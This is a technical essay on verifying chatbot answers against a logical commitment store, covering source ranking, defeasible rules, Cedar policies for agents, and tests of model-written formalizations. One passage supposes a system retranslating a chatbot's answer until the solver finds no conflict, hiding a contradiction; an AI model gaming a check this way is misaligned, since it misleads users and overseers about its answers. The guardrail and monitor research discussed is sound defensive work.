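LEDGER ranks its sources instead of adding up weights. User messages, tool results and code changes have rank 3, documents rank 2, and the assistant's own messages rank 1. A new value replaces the current one only if its source ranks at least as high, so no number of outdated documents can override a user's statement. This rule fails when a lower-ranked source is right. For example, a newer, correct document cannot replace an older statement by the user.

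### What an entry has to record

The atom overdue(ana) doesn't show who said it, when it was true or where it applies. A usable entry needs several more fields.

| Field | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | the chatbot | telling the chatbot's own commitments from what others told it |
| Source and rank | loan register, 3 | deciding which of two clashing entries to trust |
| Time in the world | from 1 March | answering questions about a particular day |
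| Time of recording | 3 March, 10:15 | reconstructing what the chatbot had to go on |
| Scope | main branch | keeping the entry away from cases it doesn't cover |
| Dependencies | loan record for the atlas | retracting whatever rests on the entry |

The two times can easily differ. Suppose Ana returns the atlas on 5 March and the clerk scans it on 6 March. The return date determines whether she was entitled to borrow on the 5th, but checking whether the chatbot followed its records that day requires the scan date. The memory engine in *Less Context, More Accuracy* (2026) stores both times for every fact, with a pointer to the fact it replaces. LEDGER stores only the time of the message, so it dates "we migrated last Tuesday" to the day the user wrote it.

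The speaker field matters more here than in an ordinary memory. LEDGER treats the assistant's own statements as guesses, so it never uses them to set a value. A commitment store has to keep those statements, but Islam and colleagues are right that the chatbot's saying "Ana has an overdue book" is no evidence that she has one. The store should record the chatbot's statement separately from the register's entry. If the two conflict, the chatbot should correct what it told the librarian, and the register should stay unchanged.

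Some evidence suggests that structured entries help. On coding conversations that Islam and colleagues generated, a version of LEDGER that can also search old messages answered 91.1% of held-out questions correctly, compared with 83.3% for a model that reread the whole history. On LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chats, both scored 74.8%, though LEDGER gave the model only about 1% as much text.

### Exceptions

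Suppose the library adds the rule "Staff may always borrow". A naive encoding places it beside the old one:

overdue(x) → ¬may_borrow(x)

staff(x) → may_borrow(x)

The solver finds the two rules consistent by themselves, because both can be true as long as no staff member has an overdue book. Once the store holds both overdue(ana) and staff(ana), it is unsatisfiable. The rules cause a problem even before anyone records Ana's job. From overdue(ana), the store entails ¬may_borrow(ana), which together with the second rule entails ¬staff(ana). If a librarian asks whether Ana works there, the solver will support the answer "no" solely because she has an overdue book.

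One repair writes the exception into the old rule as a condition:

overdue(x) ∧ ¬staff(x) → ¬may_borrow(x)

Ana may now borrow, and any SAT or SMT solver can handle the rule. However, Ben also has an overdue book, and the store can no longer refuse him without establishing that he isn't on the staff. Each exception adds another fact to establish before the rule applies. The library can deal with this by declaring its staff list complete, so that anyone missing from it counts as not staff. It must also revise old rules whenever it adds an exception. With five rules that refuse loans and four exempt groups, it may have to write 20 conditions. If it then decides that nobody with a suspended card may borrow, staff included, the staff rule needs a condition as well.

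The other repair leaves both rules alone and ranks them. Defeasible logic, which legal theorists use for this purpose, distinguishes strict rules from defeasible ones. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026), which encodes laws for robots, defines a theory as a set of facts, a set of rules and a priority relation between rules. A strict rule, written →, always delivers its conclusion. A defeasible rule, written ⇒, can lose to a conflicting rule that applies and has priority. For the library:

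r₁: overdue(x) ⇒ ¬may_borrow(x)

r₂: staff(x) ⇒ may_borrow(x)

r₂ > r₁

Both rules apply to Ana, and r₂ overrides r₁. Only r₁ applies to Ben, so he cannot borrow, and the store doesn't need to contain the fact that he isn't on the staff. When the library adds the rule about suspended cards as r₃, it declares r₃ > r₂ and edits nothing else.

Priorities don't save much writing, though. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) explains that the system has to rebut every applicable rule for the opposite conclusion before accepting one. Four exemptions and five refusals can therefore need 20 priority pairs, as many as the conditions in the first repair. Priorities also prevent a reader from telling from one rule what the library will do. If the author forgets a condition, the solver reports a contradiction as soon as a case arises. A forgotten priority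 instead leaves two rules that block each other, so the system reaches no conclusion and the chatbot has no answer for the member.

Ordinary SAT and SMT solvers also have no built-in priorities, so the designer needs another reasoning engine or a program that converts priorities into conditions. *LOGicalThought* (2025) uses another engine, one that supports priority declarations such as "penguin rule overrides bird rule". A model labels the rules and writes these declarations. *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee et al., 2026) records which rule overrides which only as an annotation for a later program to use.

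Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, instead compile chains of the form "required unless B, unless C overrides B" into plain implications for an SMT solver. They work for Aethis, which is deploying the system. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 61 of 68 questions about an invented spacecraft law without a solver, and it failed the other seven in all 70 reruns. By April, under the same model name, its error rate had fallen to 1.5%, so the March result is weak evidence that current models need help with nested exceptions. The engine made no errors on the 225 test cases, but that shows only that it applies its rules as written. LegalBench, an outside benchmark, is a better test, and on 949 of its legal questions the engine was significantly more accurate than each of three frontier models. Simpson and colleagues say that their design moves uncertainty from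 answering questions to writing the rules. People can review the rules before use, but if they overlook a missing exception, the engine will repeat the error for every applicant it affects.

Cedar's only built-in priority is that "forbid" rules override "permit" rules. Every rule is one or the other, and a request succeeds only if at least one "permit" rule matches and no "forbid" rule does. A "permit" rule for staff therefore cannot override a "forbid" rule for overdue books. To exempt staff, the rule writer has to add "unless the member is staff" to the "forbid" rule, as in the first repair.

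### Terms that resist definition

Suppose the library also spares members who return a book late "for a good reason". No list of atoms will cover every good reason. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) studied which written rules for AI agents ordinary program code can enforce, and found that it could enforce 93 of 126. The rest concerned tone, made-up information, the order of steps in a conversation, or common sense. For instance, an airline's agent must not offer compensation "unless the user explicitly asks for it", and code cannot determine what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Code can enforce this, but the tool then stays blocked for a customer who writes "I want my money back".

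Logitext, the hybrid system described in *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory*, keeps such terms in ordinary language. The author marks a clause in the document and ties it to a true-or-false variable. In one moderation policy, C₁ stands for "addressed at a group", C₂ for "the group is defined by ethnicity, gender …" and C₃ to C₅ for bias, violence and genocide. A message is disruptive if

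d = C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ (C₃ ∨ C₄ ∨ C₅)

To classify a message, a language model judges each clause and the solver, Z3, combines the results. Logitext can also write a message that fits given conditions, for example one that is disruptive but not violent. Z3 proposes truth values for the clauses, and the model checks each draft against them and revises it where they don't match. If the draft still doesn't match after a fixed number of rounds, Z3 excludes that combination of values and proposes another. A library could use this to generate borderline letters like those members might send and test its rules on them.

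For the good reasons, the library would add a variable to its rule:

overdue(x) ∧ ¬staff(x) ∧ ¬good_reason(x) → ¬may_borrow(x)

A model reads Ana's email and sets good_reason(ana). The solver treats this value like any other, although it is only a model's judgment, so the entry should name the model as its source.

Logitext beat ordinary prompting on seven of ten legal and general language tasks, each tested with 50 or 100 examples. But its losses were large, including 33% against 72% on one task about company disclosures, and its average over the ten tasks was slightly lower (62% against 64%). Sometimes the model misjudged a clause even though it got the answer right when given the whole text at once. In other cases, the annotation had joined a list of examples with "and", which turned them into requirements.

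In tests on one policy, the small model GPT-4.1 nano judged most clauses correctly. Over 100 runs on the same message, it usually judged a given clause the same way every time, whether right or wrong. It misjudged at least one clause for most messages, but the mistake often had no effect because the clause was one of several joined by "or". In a commitment store, such stable judgments can hide errors. If the model always misreads "good reason", the chatbot will treat members consistently but wrongly, and no contradiction will reveal the mistake.

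### From a medical policy to Cedar rules

Writing rules by hand takes time, so researchers have tried using models to write them. One test uses MedAgentBench, a set of 300 tasks in which an agent looks up and changes patients' records. The benchmark had no safety policy, so Hong and colleagues made one with 88 rules. GPT-5.2 drafted 50 of them, and the other 38 came from an automated hazard analysis. The team judged 57 of the rules to be within scope and 34 of those to be enforceable by code. They programmed 23 of the 34 by hand. Of the other eleven, one was already in place and ten needed medical knowledge that the team lacked, such as the right dosage units.

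Hong and colleagues ran GPT-5 on the tasks in three set-ups. It broke at least one of the 23 rules in 39% of runs when its only tools were raw web requests, and in 23% when it had a separate tool for each kind of request. Adding the guardrails to those tools reduced this to zero by construction, because the code rejects every call that breaks a rule. The agent completed its task 64% of the time with raw requests, 59% with separate tools and 67% with guardrails. The researchers suggest that the guardrails helped because a rejected call returns an explanation, which lets the agent correct itself and try again.

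Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, automated the encoding. Their program builds a Cedar vocabulary from the definitions of the agent's tools, and Gemini 3 Pro then writes rules from the agent's instructions and the policy. A deterministic critic uses Cedar's software to find syntax errors, unknown names, conflicting rules and rules that have no effect. A second critic, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges whether the rules match the meaning of the original text. Gemini 3 Pro then tries again using the criticism from both. Separately, Claude Opus 4.7 copied further restrictions from the code of Hong and colleagues' server.

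Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs from the same three set-ups and counted how many contained at least one call that these rules would block. They didn't run an agent under the rules. The last column of the table is the difference between the other two.

| Recorded runs | All runs blocked | Runs that tried to write | Runs that only read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks, raw requests | 91 of 300 | 89 of 89 | 2 of 211 |
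| Ordinary tasks, separate tools | 173 of 300 | 79 of 84 | 94 of 216 |
| Ordinary tasks, guardrails | 167 of 300 | 85 of 86 | 82 of 214 |
| Adversarial tasks, raw requests | 36 of 50 | 34 of 34 | 2 of 16 |
| Adversarial tasks, separate tools | 41 of 50 | 33 of 33 | 8 of 17 |
| Adversarial tasks, guardrails | 42 of 49 | 32 of 32 | 10 of 17 |

The high rates don't establish that the rules cover more of the policy than the 23 hand-coded ones, though Mondl and colleagues take them as evidence of this. A single rule that forbids all writing would score 100% on every row of the third column. No ordinary task involves an attempt to provoke a violation, yet the rules blocked nearly every attempt to write in those tasks, at almost the same rate as when a user was trying to manipulate the agent. Mondl and colleagues also say that runs without a write cannot be blocked, but by their own totals the rules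 blocked 94 such runs in the second row.

Some of the blocks may well be correct. The policy requires the agent to restate the patient's identity and get explicit confirmation before any write, so an agent that skips this breaks the policy even on a harmless task. The two rules that encode this requirement fired most often, 416 times each. Both depend on the same true-or-false field, which a separate program fills in by searching the conversation for the restatement and the confirmation. The field is false by default, so it has the same value whether the user refused, the agent never asked, or the program missed the reply, and one mistake in that program could block every write. In a replay, the agent also can't ask for confirmation and try again. The block rates therefore don't show how useful a live agent would be under these rules, and Mondl and colleagues say they evaluated coverage rather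 than usefulness.

The published rules cast doubt on both points. Nineteen are labeled as coming from the policy and 20 as coming from the server's code. One rule can cover several requirements, so the 19 can't be compared directly with the 23 that Hong and colleagues programmed, but the paper gives no count of its own to support the claim of wider coverage. The rules copied from the server's code account for about a third of all firings.

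One copied rule requires every order for a service, such as a lab test, to have the priority "stat", meaning immediate. It fired 280 times. But the policy forbids the agent from marking an order as urgent unless the user asked for it, and another Cedar rule enforces that. So when the user hasn't mentioned urgency, any priority breaks one of the two rules, and only an order with no priority passes both. This conflict resembles the one between the library's rules for staff and for overdue books. A check for rules that can never be satisfied together would miss it, because a "stat" order satisfies both when the user asked for urgency.

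The translation into Cedar also dropped exceptions. The policy forbids the agent to retry a failed write unless it can confirm that the first attempt had no effect. The Cedar version forbids all such retries because, according to a comment in the code, the recorded runs contain no sign of such a confirmation. Similarly, the policy requires the agent to ask whether a duplicate entry is intended, but the Cedar rule blocks all duplicates.

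A better evaluation would count harmless runs that the rules block. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this for a monitor that checks the order of an agent's actions, such as whether it validated a file before using it. On 152 runs labelled in advance, the monitor caught 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of the runs it flagged were real violations. AutoCedar guards against overblocking while the rules are being written. Besides limiting what the policy may allow, it uses the approved atoms to derive requests that the policy must allow, so a policy that forbids every write would fail.

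## Testing the translation before a fact enters the store

Suppose a librarian types "Ana renewed the atlas, so it isn't overdue", and the model stores overdue(ana). The solver then validly derives that Ana may not borrow. *CPUNeSy* points out that such an answer can be as convincing as one the model reached by making up a reasoning step.

So the translation needs a test before the fact enters the store. A solver cannot run this test alone, because it can compare two formulas but cannot compare a formula with an English sentence.

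### How translations go wrong

| Error | What the librarian wrote | What the model stored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped quantifier | "Some atlases may go out on loan" | atlas(x) → loanable(x) | the library lends every atlas |
| Two names for one predicate | "Ana's book is late" | late_return(ana) | the rule about overdue(x) never applies to Ana |
| Invented premise | "Ana has an overdue book" | overdue(ana) and owes_fine(ana) | the chatbot asks for a fine that nobody charged |
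| Lost condition | "Students may borrow laptops in term time" | student(x) → may_borrow_laptop(x) | laptops go out in August |
| Silently repaired mistake | "The atlas was due on 31 April" | due(atlas, 30 April) | nobody learns that the record is wrong |

Some sentences are especially prone to these errors. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had two models translate 227 traffic and wildlife rules from Texas law. For 26 of the rules, at least one model's translation still failed their test after every kind of repair they tried. In some cases the vocabulary lacked a predicate that the rule needed, so the model substituted a different approximation each time. Other rules nested "and" and "or", or set a numerical limit that depended on something else, and the model lost the dependence. Sometimes the model reversed the meaning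 of an exception.

Silent repairs, by contrast, arise because the translation process can reward them. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets undergraduates write mathematical proofs in ordinary language. It translates each step into Lean, a formal language with software that checks proofs, and translates the result back into ordinary language. Most systems that translate proofs aim to produce code that Lean accepts. A model with that aim may correct a student's faulty step, which teaches the student that a flawed argument is right. Guo and colleagues therefore require the translation to follow the student's own reasoning, including mistakes. Students can click on a step to see in words how the system interpreted it, so they can object to a misreading without knowing Lean. Guo and colleagues tried the system with 23 participants alongside a university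 course. However, the explanation in words is also a translation, and it can hide a repair if it describes what the student meant instead of what is in the code.

Silently repairing translations in a commitment store could hide contradictions that the solver is supposed to find. Suppose the chatbot tells Ana that she may borrow, the store entails that she may not, and the system has the model retranslate the answer until the solver finds no conflict. The model might eventually write "Ana may borrow once she returns the atlas". The store would then be consistent, but the chatbot's answer to Ana did not include that condition. A system can safely return syntax errors to the model for correction, but a conflict with the store should not trigger another translation.

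### The round trip

Amrollahi and colleagues test a translation by repeating it, so nobody has to write a correct formula for comparison. A model turns a rule into a formula, puts the formula back into words, and then turns those words into a second formula. The solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent, meaning that no situation makes one true and the other false.

Before any repair, the two formulas matched for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. When they didn't match, a model judged which of the three steps had lost the meaning, then redid that step and the later ones, up to three times. With Claude Opus 4.6 in every role, this raised the share of matches to about 85% in both areas. GPT-5.2 nearly always picked the first step as the faulty one, mainly because the prompt instructed it to examine the steps in order. When Claude did the diagnosis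 and GPT-5.2 did the rest, the share of matches rose from 83% to 91% on traffic rules and from 79% to 95% on wildlife rules.

These percentages measure agreement between formulas, which can be high even when both are wrong. The model writes the second formula from the paraphrase, without seeing the original rule. If the first translation drops "in term time", an accurate paraphrase will leave it out too, and so will the second formula. An invented premise or a silent repair will carry over in the same way. The round trip mainly detects formulas that the model cannot restate reliably, so a wrong formula that is easy to restate can pass.

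Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, tested how often this happens. They took correct formulas and changed one thing in each, for example by removing a negation or reversing an implication. On sentences from ProofWriter, a benchmark of simple facts and rules, a round-trip test accepted 90.3% of the correct formulas but rejected only 22.0% of the altered ones. They used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes of its own, but might therefore reproduce an altered formula even more reliably.

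The round trip still provides some evidence. Amrollahi and colleagues used a separate small model to compare each original rule with its paraphrase, and counted how often the two contradicted each other or seemed unrelated. These mismatches were 1.4 to 2.5 times as common among rules that failed the solver's test after repair as among rules that passed, though they also occurred in about 16% of the rules that passed.

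One of the researchers then read 25 translations without knowing the solver's verdicts. Thirteen of the 14 that had passed were faithful, but so were eight of the 11 that had failed. The other four, one that had passed and three that had failed, had only minor faults, such as a wrong bound. The sample is small, but it suggests that a library should have a person review the rules that fail rather than reject them all, since most may be sound.

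### Ranking rival translations

If a model translates the same sentence ten times, a system can also compare the resulting formulas. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) proposes ordering them by strength rather than using the obvious method of choosing the most common one. A solver groups equivalent formulas and builds what the paper calls an entailment graph, with an edge from a stronger formula u to a weaker formula v when u entails v but v does not entail u.

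The right choice depends on how the system will use the formula. If the system enforces it, every case the formula allows must comply with the original sentence, so a slightly stricter rule is safe. If the system relies on the formula as a fact, the formula must follow from the sentence. For example, if the sentence is "Ana's atlas is three weeks overdue", the library can safely store the weaker claim that Ana has an overdue book.

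The search for a rule to enforce starts with the strongest formulas and moves to weaker ones. Before each move from a formula u to a weaker formula v, it queries a language model on whether the extra cases that v allows would still comply with the sentence. The solver describes those cases exactly, as v ∧ ¬u.

One example is an Amazon Web Services (AWS) rule that every method in an "API Gateway stage", a deployed version of a web interface, must have logging switched on. Let M mean that the stage has at least one method, and L that all its methods have logging. Of ten translations, four said M → L and three said M ∧ L. A majority vote would choose M → L, which approves a stage with no methods at all. The extra cases are

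(M → L) ∧ ¬(M ∧ L), which simplifies to ¬M

The model found nothing in the rule that would make a stage without methods compliant, so the search kept M ∧ L. This was correct, because AWS treats a stage with no logging configured as a violation. The formula ¬M can also be put to whoever wrote the rule as a question: does a stage with no methods comply?

Acar and Goldweber tried this on 64 AWS rules. The translations disagreed for 20 of them, and an expert judged each method's choice for those.

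| Method | Matched the expert's reading | Safe but too strict | Too weak | Rejected every candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Model picks the most consistent candidate | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Model judges each candidate separately | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The last method used the same model as the graph but asked it about whole formulas. Its poor results suggest that the model is better at judging a small, precisely stated difference between two formulas than at judging whether a whole formula matches a sentence.

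A wrong "no" from the model only leaves the rule stricter than necessary, but a wrong "yes" can make it too weak. The solver could settle 23 of 30 "yes" answers, and 22 of those were right. In a larger test on 152 statements, the researchers inspected the choices that a model flagged as suspicious. They found three wrong "yes" answers and ten statements for which no candidate had been strict enough. Acar and Goldweber count the ten as abstentions and report that 98% of the choices were safe. But their program assumes that the strongest candidates are adequate, so it returned a formula for those ten too. Counting them as unsafe lowers the figure to 91%, and it could be lower still because nobody inspected the choices that the model didn't flag.

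The graph cannot reveal an error that all the candidates share. For the other 44 AWS rules, all the translations were equivalent, so there was no edge to ask about and the program returned the common formula without checking it against the sentence. Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote the candidates, answered the questions and flagged the suspicious choices, so a single misreading could get through all three stages.

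### An independent grammar

Clark and Katz leave the verdict to software that makes different mistakes from a language model. Their system, FOL-Proof, analyzes the sentence with the English Resource Grammar, a large set of grammatical rules that linguists wrote by hand. A fixed program converts each reading that the grammar allows into a formula, and a solver checks whether the model's translation is equivalent to any of them. "Every member reserved a book", for instance, has two readings:

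∀x (member(x) → ∃y (book(y) ∧ reserved(x, y)))

∃y (book(y) ∧ ∀x (member(x) → reserved(x, y)))

Here ∀ means "for all" and ∃ means "there is". In the first formula, members may have reserved different books, and in the second they all reserved the same one. FOL-Proof accepts either formula. It rejects a well-formed translation only after comparing that translation with every reading it can convert, and it abstains if the search is incomplete.

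The system rejected all 21,584 altered formulas from ProofWriter. On 2,000 longer sentences, half of them paired with an altered formula, it made no mistakes. The best language model judge, again Qwen2.5-7B, accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but also half of the altered ones. Clark and Katz did not test a frontier model as a judge, so their results may overstate the grammar's advantage over current models.

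They also used FOL-Proof as a filter, passing a question to a reasoning program only if the system had certified the question and every premise. Every answer given was correct, but the system left many questions unanswered.

| Benchmark | Correct answers, first translation that ran | Accuracy when answering | Correct answers, certified translations only | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
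| ProofWriter | 76.5% | 85.2% | 25.5% | 100% |
| RuleTaker | 85.3% | 88.4% | 70.2% | 100% |
| PrOntoQA | 51.1% | 98.6% | 56.7% | 100% |

A single uncertified premise prevents the system from answering a question, so coverage falls most when a question depends on many sentences. On PrOntoQA the strict policy still produced more correct answers, probably because it could use a certified translation from any of three models.

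FOL-Proof catches conditions that the model drops or adds, but it can certify a reading that the writer didn't intend. It accepted "no A is P" as a translation of sentences of the form "Some A is not P". The grammar allows this reading, though English speakers rarely mean it. In a library, the chatbot could take "Some member is not eligible" to mean that no member is eligible.

FOL-Proof also cannot handle synonyms. It matches different forms of the same word, but it cannot match "Ana still hasn't brought back the atlas" to overdue(ana), so it would not certify that translation. It handles only a limited range of English, and someone must prepare a set of conventions for each subject area.

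A rejected translation can go back to the model for repair. Out of 500 rejected formulas, the model fixed 4.8% when told only to try again, 22.8% when it also received a diagnosis, and 62.6% when it saw the nearest formulas that the grammar allows. The model may just copy one of those formulas, and the formula nearest to a mistake may not be what the writer meant.

### Restricting what the model may write

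*CPUNeSy* controls what enters the store by limiting which statements the model may propose. The system stores "predicate units", which are either facts about named things, such as overdue(ana), or Horn rules, which are if-then rules with a single conclusion. An admission gate checks what the model reads in a source differently from what the system derives.

When a fact or rule comes from a source, the gate checks that it has the right form and that the source supports it. The gate keeps the supporting evidence, then removes any fact or rule that follows from the others. For a derived conclusion, the gate requires a complete derivation from facts and rules already admitted, checks every step, and rejects derivations longer than a set limit.

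The model may propose facts only with predicates that never appear as the conclusion of a rule. In the library example, it may propose overdue(ana), which the lending rule uses as a condition, but not a statement about whether Ana may borrow. Such a statement can enter the store only when the solver derives it. If the chatbot has told Ana that she may borrow, that statement belongs in the separate record of what the chatbot has said.

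One test case concerns Chinese contract law. Chen and Zhou sign a subscription form in which they agree to conclude a contract within thirty days, and Chen then refuses without cause. From the story, the model writes four facts:

1. The document is a subscription form.
2. It provides for a future contract.
3. It makes the parties and the subject clear.
4. Chen refuses to conclude the contract.

The solver applies a rule to the first three facts and derives that the form is a preliminary contract. With the fourth fact, it derives that Chen has broken a duty, and then that Zhou may claim damages. The model is not allowed to write any of these conclusions itself.

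The researchers tested the system on 240 legal questions of this kind. Half of the questions lack one link in the chain, so the correct answer to them is "no". The researchers compared the model's own reasoning, a solver that used one translation, and the restricted system, which translated each case twice and answered only if both translations gave the same result.

| Method | Correct, all questions | Correct, questions with a missing link |
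|---|---|---|
| Model reasons in prose | 84.6% | 69.2% |
| Model reasons in prose with the relevant law supplied | 87.9% | 75.8% |
| Solver, one translation | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Solver, two agreeing translations | 97.1% | 98.3% |

The solver therefore accounts for the whole gain in accuracy. The second translation eliminated the only two wrong answers, but it added six abstentions and doubled the number of tokens. Results were similar in a test on a library of formal mathematical proofs, where the solver scored 96.5% with one translation and 95.5% with two. Reasoning in prose with a larger budget scored only 60.5%.

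The ban on writing conclusions may have helped too. In earlier runs with a wider vocabulary, both translations led to the same wrong answer on nine of the 240 legal questions. The errors in those runs included cases where the model had written the conclusion in question as a premise. With the restricted vocabulary, the two translations never led to the same wrong answer. However, only the prompt imposed the restriction, and changing the prompt can change the translations in other ways.

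The researchers later tested a version that enforces the ban in code. They inserted the forbidden conclusion into the premises of 120 questions, and the program rejected it every time. The barrier therefore works as designed, but it does not stop a false fact that uses a permitted predicate.

Another experiment isolates the effect of checking facts against the source. It uses ContractNLI, a benchmark for determining whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers kept both translations of each case fixed and added a step in which a model reread the contract and judged each fact used to reach the answer.

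| Model | Step | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | two agreeing translations | 1,533 | 252 | 306 |
| DeepSeek | the same, with facts rechecked | 1,482 | 189 | 420 |
| Seed 2.0 Lite | two agreeing translations | 858 | 128 | 51 |
| Seed 2.0 Lite | the same, with facts rechecked | 844 | 120 | 73 |

Rechecking removed a quarter of DeepSeek's wrong answers, along with 51 correct ones. Ignoring the extra computation, rechecking is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than 1.8 times as much harm as an abstention for DeepSeek, or 2.75 times as much for Seed. A library could easily meet either threshold when a librarian is at the desk to handle the withheld cases, but perhaps not at night.

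Abstentions can also outweigh the gain in reliability. On 1,100 medical calculations, requiring two agreeing readings of the patient's notes cut DeepSeek's wrong answers from 88 to 35 but raised its abstentions from 188 to 367. The system was then right on 95.2% of the questions it answered, but on only 63.5% of all questions. The same model scored 85.5% by reasoning in prose with the formulas supplied. Using this method for the questions the system had abstained on raised the overall score to 90.4%, but the extra answers had not gone through the system's checks.

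### Errors that every attempt shares

Repeating a translation helps only with errors the model makes inconsistently. A model that occasionally attaches Ana's late book to Anna will probably get it right on another attempt. But if the model always takes "the reading group meets biweekly" to mean twice a week, and the library means every two weeks, further attempts will repeat the mistake.

*CPUNeSy* gives a formula for this limit. Let β be the share of questions on which the translations tend towards the same wrong answer. On the remaining questions, suppose each attempt independently leads to the right answer with a probability of at least ½ + δ. If the system makes k attempts and gives the majority's answer, or abstains when there is no majority, the probability of a wrong answer is at most

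β + e^(−2kδ²)

More attempts shrink the second term but don't change β. Suppose the attempts share a misreading on 4% of questions and each is right 90% of the time on the rest, so that δ is 0.4. The upper bound on the error rate is then 4.17% with 20 attempts, and 57% with two, which is too loose to be useful. If each attempt repeats the shared mistake 90% of the time, at least 3.99% of the answers will be wrong even with 20 attempts. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks also translate the same text more than once, and the same limit applies to any errors their translations share.

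Tests of five models on the 240 legal questions are consistent with this. The table compares the restricted system's results with each model's better score in prose.

| Model | Better score in prose | Two agreeing translations and solver |
|---|---|---|
| K3 | 87.9% | 97.1% |
| K2.6 | 88.3% | 94.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 84.6% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.0% | 82.1% |

DeepSeek-chat and Qwen2.5-72B made the same mistake in both translations more often than K3, the model in the earlier comparison, so agreement was a poor guide to whether their answers were right. Even with a single translation, which avoids the extra abstentions for disagreement, the solver scored lower with these two models than the models did when they answered in prose. The solver's large gain with K3 therefore depended on good translations.

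Before relying on agreement between two translations, a library could translate a sample of its own sentences twice, have someone mark the errors, and count how often both translations of a sentence are wrong. The researchers recommend this kind of calibration but have not yet done it. If the two translations share many errors, the library needs a check that is likely to make different ones, such as a grammar, a different model or a person.

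Some facts don't need to be translated. The loan register already records which books are overdue, so a short program can write overdue(ana) directly into the store. The lending rules do need translating, but there are few enough for a librarian to read each formula before it takes effect. The statements people make in conversation also need translating, and there are too many for a librarian to review one by one.

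## Checking an answer against the store

Once the store holds facts and rules that have passed these tests, the system can translate each new reply and compare it with them.

### Premises, conclusion and verdict

The reply "Ana has an overdue book, so she may not borrow" gives a reason and draws a consequence from it. A checker translates such a reply into premises P, the circumstances that the reply takes for granted, and a conclusion C, which is what it asserts about them. If M is the store, the solver needs at most three satisfiability tests:

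1. If M and P cannot be true together, the premises contradict the store.
2. If M, P and C cannot all be true, the conclusion contradicts the store.
3. If M, P and ¬C cannot all be true, the store and the premises entail the conclusion.

The premises have to come first because impossible ones would seem to entail both C and ¬C.

An, Bayless and colleagues use these tests in Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks (*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*) and add three verdicts for replies that never reach the solver. The table applies all seven verdicts to a library store that contains overdue(ana) and the lending rule but nothing about Ben. M ∧ P ⊨ C means that M and P together entail C. The last column follows AWS's advice in *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*.

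| Verdict | Condition | Example | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too complex | the text or its translation exceeds a size limit | a reply that goes through every library rule | split the reply, or say that it is unverified |
| Ambiguous | the translations disagree | "They can take it home" | ask what the speaker meant |
| Untranslatable | the vocabulary doesn't cover the reply | "You might enjoy this novel" | send it unchecked, or use another filter |
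| Impossible | M ⊨ ¬P | "Ana has no overdue books, so she may borrow" | check the premises, then the store |
| Invalid | M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C | "Ana may borrow" | rewrite or block the reply |
| Valid | M ∧ P ⊨ C | "Ana may not borrow" | send the reply and log the proof |
| Satisfiable | M ∧ P entails neither C nor ¬C | "Ben may borrow" | add the missing condition, ask about it, or send the reply with a caveat |

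The verdict "satisfiable" means that an answer is consistent with the store but not entailed by it. This is narrower than the meaning in logic, where a conclusion that follows from premises that can all be true together is also satisfiable.

The impossible and invalid examples contain the same mistake about Ana. They get different verdicts only because one states a reason, which the translation treats as a premise. In *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*, AWS recommends rewriting an invalid reply but asking the user to clarify an impossible one. Ana can't clarify a false premise that the chatbot made up, so the library should also record who supplied each premise.

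Each claim in a reply gets its own verdict, and the worst of these becomes the overall verdict. AWS ranks the verdicts, from worst to best, as ambiguous, impossible, invalid, satisfiable and valid. An application that checks only the overall verdict may therefore ask a member to explain an unclear sentence and miss a false one in the same reply.

### From a policy document to a verdict

Amazon released a preview of the service in December 2024 (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)*, 2024) and made it generally available in August 2025. AWS promised "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that replies follow a company's rules in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). That is true of the solver's part of the work, but AWS warns customers that the language models may make errors in the translation.

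A customer first uploads a document, such as a staff handbook. The service splits it into passages, and a language model picks out the statements it can formalize and writes variables and rules for them in SMT-LIB, a standard notation for SMT solvers. The service sends any syntax errors back to the model for repair. It then joins the passages, merging variables whose descriptions seem to mean the same thing and renaming variables that share a name but differ in meaning. This should catch many duplicates like overdue and late_return, though the comparison is statistical and can be wrong. From one 274-page document, the service produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

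The notation has true-or-false values, numbers and fixed lists, but no "all" or "some". A variable such as isEntryAllowed refers to whichever case the reply is about. Each variable also has a description in words, which AWS considers the most important factor in translating replies accurately. If tenureMonths is described only as "how long the employee has worked", the translator may not turn "two years" into 24 months.

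The policy contains rules but no facts about particular people, so it has no record of what the chatbot said earlier. The service tests whether a reply agrees with the policy, so two replies about Ana can each be consistent with the policy but contradict each other. To detect the contradiction, an application has to send the relevant earlier commitments along with the new reply.

Customers can correct a policy before they use it. The service warns them about unused variables and contradictory rules, uses fixed templates to show each rule in English, and links each rule to the sentences it came from. It also supports two kinds of test. In one, a person writes a question and answer with the expected verdict, but a failure may come from either the rules or the translation. In the other, the solver generates a situation directly from the rules, and a person decides whether the verdict on it is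 right. This test doesn't translate a reply, so any mistake must be in the rules.

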